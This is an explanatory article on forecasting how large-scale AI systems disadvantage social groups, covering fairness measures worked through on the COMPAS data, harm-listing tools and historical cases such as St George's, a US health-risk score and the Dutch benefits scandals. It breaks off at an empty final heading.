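# Forecasting fairness harms from AI systems deployed at large scale

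## What a forecast of fairness harm has to state

Forecasting fairness harm means predicting, before an AI system is widely used, which social groups it will disadvantage, by how much, and how many people it will harm. A fairness harm is a loss, denial or insult that falls more heavily on one social group because of how a system works or how people use it. The systems sort job applications, score borrowers, read medical images, transcribe speech and predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers, researchers, regulators and the organisations that buy the systems make these forecasts.

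One reason to forecast fairness harms before release is that AI applications can do damage quickly and on a large scale, as Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Another is that the right repair depends on the cause, and some repairs are only practical early. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine two colleagues in medical research. One trains a model to detect heart attacks and sees that it misses more cases in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other trains a model to pick lab technicians from their résumés and sees that it favours men. He adds more women's résumés, but nothing changes, because the problem is in the human ratings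 he trained the model to predict. A team that works this out before launch can choose another target before the model is used to reject applicants.

### Kinds of fairness harm

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five themes. Two of these, interpersonal harms and harms to social systems, include much besides unequal treatment of groups. Fairness forecasts usually cover the other three.

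An allocative harm occurs when a group gets less of some good, such as jobs, loans or care. A loan-approval model causes allocative harm if it turns down more creditworthy women than creditworthy men. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or leaves out a group. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine-generated sentence denying that bisexuality is real, which it classes as erasure. Quality of service is unequal when a system works worse for some people than for others. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that speech recognition works worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

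One kind of fairness harm can lead to another. Raman and colleagues point out that if a court relies on automatic transcripts, errors that cluster in one group's speech can enter the official record and affect judgments. Poor service then becomes an allocative harm, and a forecast that covered only transcription errors would miss the effect on the judgment, which matters most to the defendant.

Corvi and colleagues also separate what a system does from what its behaviour causes in the world. An output's effect on people's beliefs or feelings may come later. Most of the available tools measure the output. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics evaluations, counts 53 measures that signal quality-of-service harm, and 90.6% of them assess the model or its outputs by statistical or mathematical methods. So much of what is called forecasting harm is forecasting system behaviour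 and inferring the harm from it. Forecasting behaviour can be sensible, provided the forecaster states that the harm is inferred.

### From a list of risks to a forecast

A forecast has to state something that later events could prove wrong. A list of risks can help a team decide what to forecast, but it doesn't meet this requirement. For example, *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms with the help of participants, includes a matrix for hiring that links types of bias to types of harm. For job applicants, it scores the link between evaluation bias and lost opportunity at 72%. That figure describes an association that people perceived, not the chance that an applicant will lose a job or the share of applicants who will.

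Measuring harm after release is the opposite case: the numbers are real, but they arrive once people have already borne the consequences. A forecast has to be as specific as the later measurement, and it has to exist beforehand. In practice that means fixing six things:

- The system and its use. "The model" is not enough, because the same general-purpose model may draft emails in one firm and rank candidates in another. Raman and colleagues decline to prescribe fairness outcomes for general-purpose AI for exactly this reason: the context is missing. The forecast should also name the cut-off score, who acts on the output, and whether other organisations rely on the same system (algorithmic monoculture).
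- The groups, and how anyone will know who belongs to them. Combinations can matter. Suresh and Guttag cite facial analysis software that performed significantly worse on dark-skinned women, a result that separate averages by sex and by skin tone could blur.
- The measure of harm.
- The comparison, which is usually the present human process. A gap between groups says little about what the system changed if the recruiters or judges it replaces had a gap of their own.
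- The period. A figure for the first year may not hold in the third, particularly if there is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data that shape its later outputs.
- The probability, since a forecaster who gives only a best guess has not said how surprising a different result would be.

The measure causes the most trouble, and it takes some arithmetic to see why.

### The measures, from one table of counts

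The best-known dispute in this field is about COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of offending again. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). The reporters obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, gave defendants in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with criminal records to see who was arrested again within two years. They counted scores of 5 and above as "higher risk".

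| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher rating, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low rating, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher rating, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable decision. Here the favourable decision is a low rating, so the rate is (990 + 532) / 3,696 = 41.2% for Black defendants and (1,139 + 461) / 2,454 = 65.2% for white defendants. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. With only these two groups, the ratio for Black defendants is 41.2 / 65.2 = 0.63.

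US employment law has a threshold for this ratio, called the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, adopted it in its 1978 guidelines. According to the EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so an impact ratio under 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The rule does not cover COMPAS, which is not a hiring tool, but its ratio of 0.63 would fall well below the threshold. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger differences may not if they are based on small numbers.

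The rule may soon lose its official standing. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not change the underlying statute, which lets people challenge hiring practices for their unequal effects, and the National Law Review notes that a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The impact ratio will therefore probably remain in use after the guidelines are gone, whether or not the 0.8 threshold does.

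Neither the selection rate nor the impact ratio depends on whether decisions were right. The false positive rate does, because it is the share of people who should not be flagged whom the system flags anyway. For Black defendants that is 805 / (990 + 805) = 44.8%, and for white defendants 349 / (1,139 + 349) = 23.5%. The false positive share divides the same number of wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group, which gives 805 / 3,696 = 21.8% and 349 / 2,454 = 14.2%. The false positive rate describes the risk to a person who will not reoffend. To estimate how many people will be wrongly flagged, a forecaster multiplies the false positive share by the population. Confusing the two measures would misstate the disparity, since the Black figure is 1.9 times the white one for the rate and 1.5 times for the share.

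Data errors can also affect the false positive rate and the false positive share differently. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a processing error that had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changed the false positive rates, but it raised the false positive share for all defendants together from about 18% to about 21%, because that share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of people who do not reoffend.

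A forecast also has to state the cut-off for "high risk", because the cut-off can change the size of the disparity. ProPublica found that Black defendants were roughly twice as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk rating, and three times as likely when it counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk.

### Why the measures conflict

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, chiefly because of that gap in false positive rates. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that Northpointe disputed the analysis but declined to share its calculations, which it called proprietary. But ProPublica's own table supported a defence of the tool. Among defendants with a higher rating, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. By this measure, called predictive value, a higher rating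 meant nearly the same thing for both groups and, if anything, understated the risk for Black defendants.

Both sets of figures are correct. This is possible because 51% of the Black defendants in the table were arrested again, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how a tool can perform identically for two groups on two measures and very differently on a third. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 500 in the first and 300 in the second will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of future reoffenders, and 60% of its flags are correct. In the first group, it flags 500 people, 300 correctly and 200 wrongly. Since 500 people in that group will not reoffend, the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, it flags 300 people, 180 correctly and 120 wrongly. Since 700 people in that group will not reoffend, the false positive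 rate is about 17%.

Making the third measure equal across the groups would make one of the others unequal. If the tool also wrongly flagged 40% of the second group's non-reoffenders, it would flag 280 people wrongly and 180 correctly, so only 39% of its flags in that group would be right.

In general, if *p* is the proportion of a group who reoffend, *v* the predictive value and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, then

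false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*

When *p* differs between groups, *v*, *s* and the false positive rate cannot all be equal unless the tool makes no false positives or flags no reoffenders. By the formula, the difference in arrest rates in the COMPAS counts would alone make the Black false positive rate 1.63 times the white one. The actual ratio is higher, at 1.91, because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants partly offset this. Some conflict between the measures was therefore unavoidable, but the arrest rates alone did not determine its size in Broward County.

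The "true rates" in ProPublica's data are rates of arrest, not of offending. Suresh and Guttag describe factories where managers who monitor one site more closely find more errors there, whatever the quality of the work. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the real rates of offending are closer together than 51% and 39%, and some of what looks arithmetically unavoidable results from using arrest records.

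This conflict is also distinct from the claim that fairness reduces accuracy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) disputes that claim, arguing that it wrongly assumes the unconstrained model's prediction was optimal, and that fairness constraints can improve decisions. The article also finds that widely used models make existing biases worse. If that holds more generally, a forecaster cannot take the expected gap directly from historical records.

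None of this settles which measure is right. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge wants a given score to mean the same for every defendant. The law is of limited help. Schwartz and colleagues observe that US regulators and courts have no uniform approach to measuring unlawful bias. A forecaster can still name the measure in advance, or name several and predict each. Otherwise, someone can make almost any outcome look fair by choosing the measure afterwards.

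### An invented résumé screener

Suppose a company builds a résumé screener that recommends applicants for interview. In this invented example, the screener handles 1,000,000 applications a year, 200,000 of them from members of group B. It recommends 50% of the other 800,000.

If it recommends 48% of group B's, the impact ratio is 48 / 50 = 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio would not reach 0.8 until group B's rate fell to 40%. Yet two percentage points of 200,000 applications is 4,000 recommendations a year. With this many applications, the gap is about 16 times the standard error, the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce, so it is not due to chance. At an employer with 100 applicants, the same gap could not be distinguished from chance variation. The proviso about smaller differences in the EEOC's guidelines fits a case like this one, and the dispute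 would be over whether 4,000 recommendations are significant in practical terms.

Whether the screener does harm compared with the present depends on what it replaces. If human recruiters recommended 50% of applications from every group, group B loses 4,000 recommendations a year. If they recommended only 46% of group B's applications, the group gains 4,000, although the screener still favours other applicants. Selection rates also don't show whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. Measuring that would take evidence about how people who weren't hired would have performed.

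A usable forecast for the invented screener might state that, in its first year at the employers that have bought it and at the current cut-off score, the screener will recommend 50% of all other applications and, with 80% probability, between 47% and 49% of group B's. It would also state that recruiters now recommend 50% of both. If group B's rate turns out to be 45%, the impact ratio is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, but the rate is outside the forecast range and group B has lost 10,000 recommendations instead of the expected 4,000.

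## Listing the possible harms of a planned system

The forecast for the invented screener depended on two earlier choices, to watch group B and to count lost recommendations as the harm. A team makes such choices from a list of possible harms that it draws up before testing anything, so nobody will design a test for a harm missing from the list.

A useful entry names a use of the system, the people it affects, something that goes wrong, and the harm that follows. It helps to work through these in order. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) asked 42 Google employees to list the harms of an AI feature, and most began with the ways the feature could fail. That approach turns up wrong answers, but it can miss the harm a system does when it works as intended.

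*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) lists possible harms in a grid, with a row for each kind of person affected and a column for each way the system can go wrong. Its hiring example has rows for the applicant, other and future applicants, the hiring manager, the employer, the developers, the applicant's family and friends, and applicants from particular demographic groups. Going through every cell makes it harder to overlook someone.

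For the invented screener, part of the list might look like this:

| Use | People affected | What goes wrong | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters interview the applicants it recommends | Women returning to work after raising children | It treats a gap in employment as a lack of experience | They lose interviews (allocative) |
| Employers reject everyone else automatically | Applicants with foreign degrees | It gives no credit for universities it doesn't recognise | They lose interviews, and no recruiter sees the mistake (allocative) |
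| Applicants upload résumés through its web form | Blind applicants who use screen readers | The form doesn't work with their software | They spend hours applying, or give up (unequal quality of service) |
| Recruiters read its short reason for each score | Applicants with non-English names | It describes them as poor communicators | The description demeans them, whatever the decision (representational) |
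| Employers use it for every vacancy | Members of group B who never apply | They hear that their friends were all rejected | They miss jobs they might have got (allocative) |

The career-gap harm can occur without a malfunction because the screener, like the model that picked lab technicians, may have learned past recruiters' preferences. The employer has made the foreign-degree harm worse by turning the screener's advice into automatic rejection, a source of harm that *ECHO* calls deployment bias.

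People who never apply are the easiest to leave out of the list, and the usual measures can't detect harm to them. Suppose, in the invented example, that 10% of group B's 200,000 applications stop coming because people have given up. At a recommendation rate of 48%, the group loses 9,600 recommendations a year, more than twice the 4,000 it loses through the gap in rates. Yet if the missing applicants resemble the rest, that rate stays at 48% and the impact ratio at 0.96.

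Records of past harm are also a reason to look beyond the user. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorts real incidents by who was harmed. Harms to autonomy were the most common, and in all but one case they fell on people or organisations other than the system's user. Those incidents involve only generative AI, but a résumé screener can also harm people other than its user, because the recruiter uses it and the applicant bears the consequences.

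Entries also need enough detail for someone to check them. The instructions for an AI brainstorming tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) give "Creates bias in the system" as an example of a bad entry. The good example, that the system misclassifies résumés with non-English names as lower quality, is specific enough to test.

### Writing scenarios

One way to list possible harms is scenario writing, in which participants write stories about a possible future, with a setting, characters and a chain of events, and researchers identify the harms in them. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) used this method in *Anticipating Impacts* to study generative AI in the news. They recruited 156 people living in the European Union, 52 each from the general public, content creators and technology developers, and the final sample was 119. Each participant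 wrote about 300 words on how the technology could do harm five years later. The public wrote from the viewpoint of a news consumer, and the two professional groups wrote from their own.

The groups expected different impacts, which is the main reason to ask more than one. The study's design can't show which group was right. The researchers state that scenario writing aims for plausibility rather than prediction, which they consider impossible. They told participants that good scenarios are creative, specific, believable and plausible, and offered a £2 bonus for the best tenth.

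Those instructions suit a search for ideas but would suit a forecast poorly, because each added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely that everything in it will happen. The participants had also read a short account of generative AI's limitations, including bias, before they wrote, so the number of stories that mention bias would partly reflect that briefing.

### Tools that suggest harms

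Gathering stories takes time and money, so several groups have built tools in which a language model supplies some of the ideas. In AHA!, short for Anticipating Harms of AI, a model reads a description of a planned system and proposes the people affected. For each cell of the grid, the tool then writes a short unfinished story addressed to the reader. In one such story, you are an applicant and the system has wrongly judged you unqualified. Crowd workers or a language model complete the story with a harm.

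Buçinca and colleagues ran the tool on five imagined systems, for hiring, lending, diagnosis, content moderation and monitoring workplace messages. They collected 4,113 harms from 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The people and the model produced similar numbers of distinct harms but significantly different types, and together they covered more types than either did alone. Wrongly accepting someone led to different harms than wrongly rejecting someone. In pilot runs, when a story left unclear how anyone would use the system's output, both the workers and the model described bad uses instead of consequences. This is another reason to decide how the output will be used before listing harms.

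The researchers also interviewed nine responsible AI professionals. The interviewees found harms in the tool's output that they believed they would have missed, but warned that instead of thinking up harms, users could face the demanding job of reviewing thousands of them.

Farsight works inside the tools people use to write prompts for a language model. It compares the prompt with news reports of past AI incidents and displays the closest matches. A model then suggests possible uses, the people each use would affect, and the harms to them, in a diagram the user can edit. A reduced version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the diagram.

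Wang and colleagues tested the tools with 42 participants, divided into three groups of 14. Everyone first listed harms of an email summariser without help. One group then used Farsight on a different task, another used Farsight Lite, and the third used a written guide combining Microsoft's advice on anticipating harm with the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Finally, everyone listed harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, the Farsight group listed 2.42 more harms than at the start, the Farsight Lite group listed 3.00 more, and the written guide group listed 0.14 fewer.

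Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the 989 harms that the sessions produced, without knowing which tool had been used for each. No tool significantly changed the average likelihood or severity rating. The ratings are too noisy to give much support to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the harms stayed the same. Agreement between raters was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4.

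Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a harm. One harm Farsight generated was that students who don't use a maths tutoring app may feel left behind. Several participants thought this was crucial, while others objected to blaming an AI feature for harm to people who don't have it. A forecasting team would have to settle this question before counting anyone, because the answer determines whether people who never apply should be listed among those the screener could harm.

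A higher count doesn't necessarily mean better coverage of fairness, either. Some participants reported thinking more about under-represented groups after using the written guide, which did worst on the count. Farsight also helped participants think about fairness. It suggested that personnel departments might use a toxic-language detector to screen job applicants. One participant then reasoned that the detector would probably misjudge and reject more people from under-represented groups, undermining the company's efforts to hire them.

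*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write stories about a health app helping or hurting someone. Human readers then have to think of the harms themselves. Forty-five participants, in three groups of 15, wrote about possible uses of a health system. One group had no stories, one read a pair of stories, and one read the stories and also joined a discussion with simulated experts.

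The totals were close, at 62, 69 and 68 harms, but their distribution across categories was very different. Without stories, three categories (damage to health or well-being, loss of a service, and loss of privacy) made up 79% of the answers. With stories and discussion, the same three made up 43%. More importantly for fairness, the paper's counts show that representational harms came up 2 times without stories and 12 times in each of the other conditions.

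This apparently large gain may come from participants repeating what they had just read. The instructions for the story-writing model called for unfair or stereotyped predictions, especially about race, gender and social background. The two human coders who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Zhao and colleagues say that they measure breadth and do not claim that every harm on a broad list is plausible.

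*RiskLens* (2026) reviews several other tools with similar aims, including some that draw on documented incidents. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* trains models on press reports to generate lists of possible impacts, and judges the output on coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility.

All of these evaluations measure the number, variety, or plausibility of the ideas. None followed a real system after launch to see which of the listed harms occurred, so they can't show that a longer or more plausible list is more accurate. Breadth is still a sensible goal at this stage because a mistaken entry takes only some time to check, while a missing entry may leave a group without any test.

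Probabilities have to come from another source, and they are easier to estimate in parts. In the survey in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), respondents judge how likely a failure is, and then how likely a particular consequence would be if the failure happened. For the invented screener, a team might estimate a 40% chance that it marks down career gaps and, if it does, a 50% chance that employers reject those applicants without a second look, which makes the chance of both 20%. Both estimates are guesses, but a test of the screener can improve the first and a survey of employers can improve the second.

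### What developers list and what the press reports

Comparing what developers worry about with what later goes wrong seems a direct check on their foresight. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to doing this on a large scale. In July 2024, the researchers collected 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, which the researchers reduced to 2,863 distinct risks by removing repeats.

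They compared the risks the developers mentioned with two other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository holds 967 risks from 43 frameworks, written mostly by researchers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, held 869 incidents in January 2025. They used a language model to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories.

| Category | Share of developers' mentions | Share of incidents |
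|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Researchers gave more space than developers to socioeconomic and environmental harm (18%), malicious use (17%), privacy and security (12%) and over-reliance (7%), and less to misinformation (6%). Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups pay too little attention to fraud, manipulation and misinformation, which depend on how people choose to use a system. They regard the researchers' interest in social harms as foresight, because these harms take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news.

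The top row can't show that developers over-predict discrimination, mainly because the comparison doesn't match predictions with outcomes. The incidents did not come from the models whose cards the researchers read. Most of those models handle language, while the incidents include a warehouse robot puncturing a can of bear spray.

Incidents also enter the database through press coverage. A faked video of a politician is public, but an applicant whom a screener rejects usually gets a standard email and has no way to compare their treatment with that of other applicants, so there is often no story to report. If this is typical, the 27% understates discrimination in hiring and lending. Incident counts also measure the size of a harm poorly, because one entry may involve a single person or a million.

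The developers' figure also has problems. Because 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, the 37,401 mentions represent far fewer separate judgements. Rao and colleagues kept the repeats on the grounds that risks and harms also recur in research papers and news reports, but the incident database groups all the reports of one event together. Copying may not have changed the share much, since the paper also gives 44% for the catalogue without repeats, but the figure still partly reflects which warnings people paste. Many warnings, such as that a model "makes mistakes", are too vague to be predictions. A label like the one in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) would help here. That paper compares company disclosures with 1,901 incidents and labels whether a passage concerns the company's own AI, someone else's, or AI in general.

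The category also includes harms unrelated to fairness. Within the 44%, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation account for 24 points, exposure to toxic content for 12, and unequal performance across groups for 8. Toxic content doesn't always disadvantage a particular group, as when a chatbot swears at everyone. Excluding it would lower the developers' share to 32%, but a valid comparison would also have to exclude it from the incidents.

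Finally, shares have to add up to 100%, so a surge in one kind of incident shrinks the shares of all the others. Fraud and other malicious uses are 22% of incidents but only 4% of developers' mentions. Excluding malicious use and misinformation from both counts, discrimination and toxicity make up 51% of mentions and 42% of incidents. This narrows the gap from 17 percentage points to about 10, even though discrimination happened just as often.

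The catalogue is more useful for finding harms to list than for scoring systems. Its most specific items are languages, dialects or types of input that a particular model handles badly, and a team planning to use that model can test those cases.

### Who gets asked

Model cards list the harms that developers thought of, and Rao and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out users and affected communities. The case for asking them is that experts tend to overlook what lies outside their own experience. Kieslich and colleagues cite research showing that expert foresight is prone to bias, and *ECHO* combines judgements from members of the public with those of a language model for the same reason. One Google employee in the Farsight study admitted starting from a very American point of view and not considering that a government might use the feature for surveillance.

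The argument that affected people name harms that developers miss is stronger than the evidence for it. Buçinca and colleagues showed that crowd workers and a language model produce different lists of harms, but the workers only imagined being rejected applicants, and the study did not compare them with developers. Kieslich and colleagues did compare developers with the public, but on news rather than decisions about individuals. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams filled in formal impact assessments for imaginary systems, including a chatbot that interviews job candidates. Their answers suggest that such forms can prompt people to think of harms, but the participants had not been affected by the systems they assessed.

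Most participants in the healthcare study had technical backgrounds, but one still named the kind of harm that wide consultation is meant to find. This participant, who had not read any story, objected that a system that judges people by their facial expressions is unfair to those who don't naturally smile. A developer could test for this harm if someone pointed it out.

For the invented screener, the people to ask would include parents returning to work, applicants with foreign degrees, blind applicants, and members of group B who have stopped applying. They should write their own list before they see the developers' list or a model's suggestions, because people who start from a finished list tend to comment on what is on it. Separate lists also make it possible to count the harms that only the applicants named and, after launch, to see how many happened.

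## Learning from past cases of discrimination by automated systems

Past cases help a team judge which possible harms are realistic, because the harm in them did happen and someone usually recorded how. To use a precedent, the team works out the mechanism that produced the harm, checks whether the planned system meets the same conditions, and asks what people could have known before launch. A precedent gives forecasters little to act on if only years of outcomes could have exposed the problem. In the four cases below, much of the evidence was available early.

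### St George's: copying past decisions

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote rules to imitate their decisions, hoping to save time and make the process more consistent. In 1979, the program and the human assessors scored the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

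The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse, and a non-European name could add 15 points, while being a woman added 3 on average. In *A Racist Episode* (Collier, 2020), Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, recalls discovering this by chance in November 1986, when he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was using the program. He asked Evans to score one application twice, changing only the sex and ethnicity. The application scored 19 as a white man's, which would have earned an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman's, which would not. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties combined. This was a small paired audit, a test that compares the decisions on two cases that are identical except for signs of group membership.

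*A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year to St George's medical school may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Over four years, that would be as many as 240 people. About 70% of those interviewed received an offer, so if the excluded applicants would have done equally well, they lost up to 42 offers a year. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found the school guilty of discrimination. Hansard's *St George's medical school* (1988) records that the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures. It also offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

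Anyone who read the program's rules could have seen the penalties before 1982. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. The 1979 trial could not have exposed the bias, because it treated close agreement with the human assessors as a success, and the assessors had the same bias. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no new bias. A forecast that compared it only with the existing human process would therefore have predicted almost no change. That forecast might have been right, even though applicants kept losing interviews because of the bias.

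### A health-risk score: cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of them in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients.

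The researchers used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

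The manufacturer confirmed the problem in national data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. That reduction was measured in existing records, and it did not help patients who had already missed out on care.

The developer knew from the start that the algorithm predicted cost. The algorithm would still have passed a routine accuracy test, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The benchmark itself was biased, as at St George's. Detecting the bias required a second measure, the number of chronic illnesses, which the hospital could already calculate from its own records.

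### Childcare benefits: nationality and harsh enforcement

The Dutch state reimburses parents for part of their childcare costs, from 33.3% for high-income families to 96% for low-income ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the tax authorities adopted in 2013 to score applications for the risk of error. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave higher scores to applicants without it. A high score suspended a family's payments and sent the file to a civil servant, who could not see what had produced the score.

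The enforcement rules determined how much money a family lost when it was wrongly flagged. Officials could reclaim all past benefits over a missing signature. If a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, they also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, which meant the parent could not repay in instalments. Poorer families had received larger subsidies, so they had to repay more for the same mistake. In a hypothetical example, two families each have a childcare bill of €8,000 and officials reclaim the whole benefit. The low-income family must repay €7,680 at once, while the high-income family owes €2,664 and may pay in instalments.

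The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021. By June, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each, a total of at least €570 million. Amnesty International states that much of the harm came from policies other than the model, so not all 42,000 were victims of the model. It also criticises the payments for offering no specific redress for discrimination.

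The official inquiry into the use of nationality was slow. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip in April 2017, according to its report *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2020). That July, the tax authorities told it that they did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019, the head of the benefits department conceded that the tax authorities' answers had been wrong or incomplete. In 2020, seven years after the model was introduced, the regulator concluded that using nationality in it was unnecessary and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other violations.

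In this case, a forecaster would have needed no outcome data to foresee the harm, because the list of inputs included citizenship and the penalties were written policy. According to Amnesty International, the tax authorities did not assess the human rights risks before they used the model. A test limited to the model's scores would have missed most of the harm to each family, which came from the repayment rules.

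### Student grants: apparently neutral criteria

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education used a risk profile to help decide which students to check for grant fraud. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and some claim it while living at home. The profile scored students on their type of education, age, and distance from the parental home, and did not use nationality or ethnicity.

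Criteria like these can burden one group more than another if more of its members meet them. In a hypothetical example, an agency investigates every student who lives within five kilometres of their parents, which covers 100 of 1,000 students in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B. If 10% of the students investigated in each group are cheating, the agency investigates 90 honest students from group A and 270 from group B. That is 9% of all students in group A and 27% in group B, although the rule is the same for everyone and equally accurate for both groups.

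In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a tool for finding unequal treatment without data on ethnicity to analyse the scores of more than 250,000 students. The tool highlighted known disparities between students with a non-European migration background and other students. The researchers developed it because privacy law can leave organisations and auditors without data on protected groups. Without such data, an agency can't compare selection rates directly, which may help a disparity persist.

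The discrimination in this case took about eleven years to come out. Dutch journalists reported in 2023 that students with a migration background made up most of those contesting fraud accusations, and the agency stopped using the profile. The government apologised in 2024 and later promised about €61 million to more than 10,000 students. A team could have checked the criteria in 2012 by asking the national statistics office how age, education and distance from home varied with migration background. Checking past fraud findings would have been less reliable, because those findings depend on whom investigators chose to check. Predictive policing has the same problem.

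### Checking whether a precedent transfers

The invented résumé screener resembles St George's if it learned from recruiters' past decisions. But the forecast assumed that recruiters now recommend 50% of applications from every group. A faithful copy of those recruiters would also recommend about 50% of group B's, so copying them can't explain the expected rate of 48%. The developer may have trained the screener on other recruiters' decisions, or something else may cause the gap. The precedent could still apply to a smaller group, such as women returning to work, whom recruiters may mark down even if they recommend the larger groups at equal rates. The next step would be to compare past decisions on applicants with and without career gaps.

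The health-risk case applies to the screener if the screener predicts a proxy for the quality employers want, and that proxy is less accurate for one group. An interview decision is a proxy for that quality. The developer could compare interview decisions with later job performance, but only for people the employers hired.

The childcare case applies only partly to the screener, which has no field for nationality, and a single rejection does not leave an applicant owing thousands of euros. But when employers reject everyone the screener doesn't recommend, a score has serious consequences and nobody is in a position to notice a mistake, as in the childcare case. To check for the mechanism in the student-grant case, the developer can count how many people in each group meet each criterion, such as a local address or an unbroken career.

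Each comparison produces a specific check, which a general resemblance such as "both systems select people" would not. That resemblance would also fit thousands of systems that have little else in common with St George's.

### What incident databases collect

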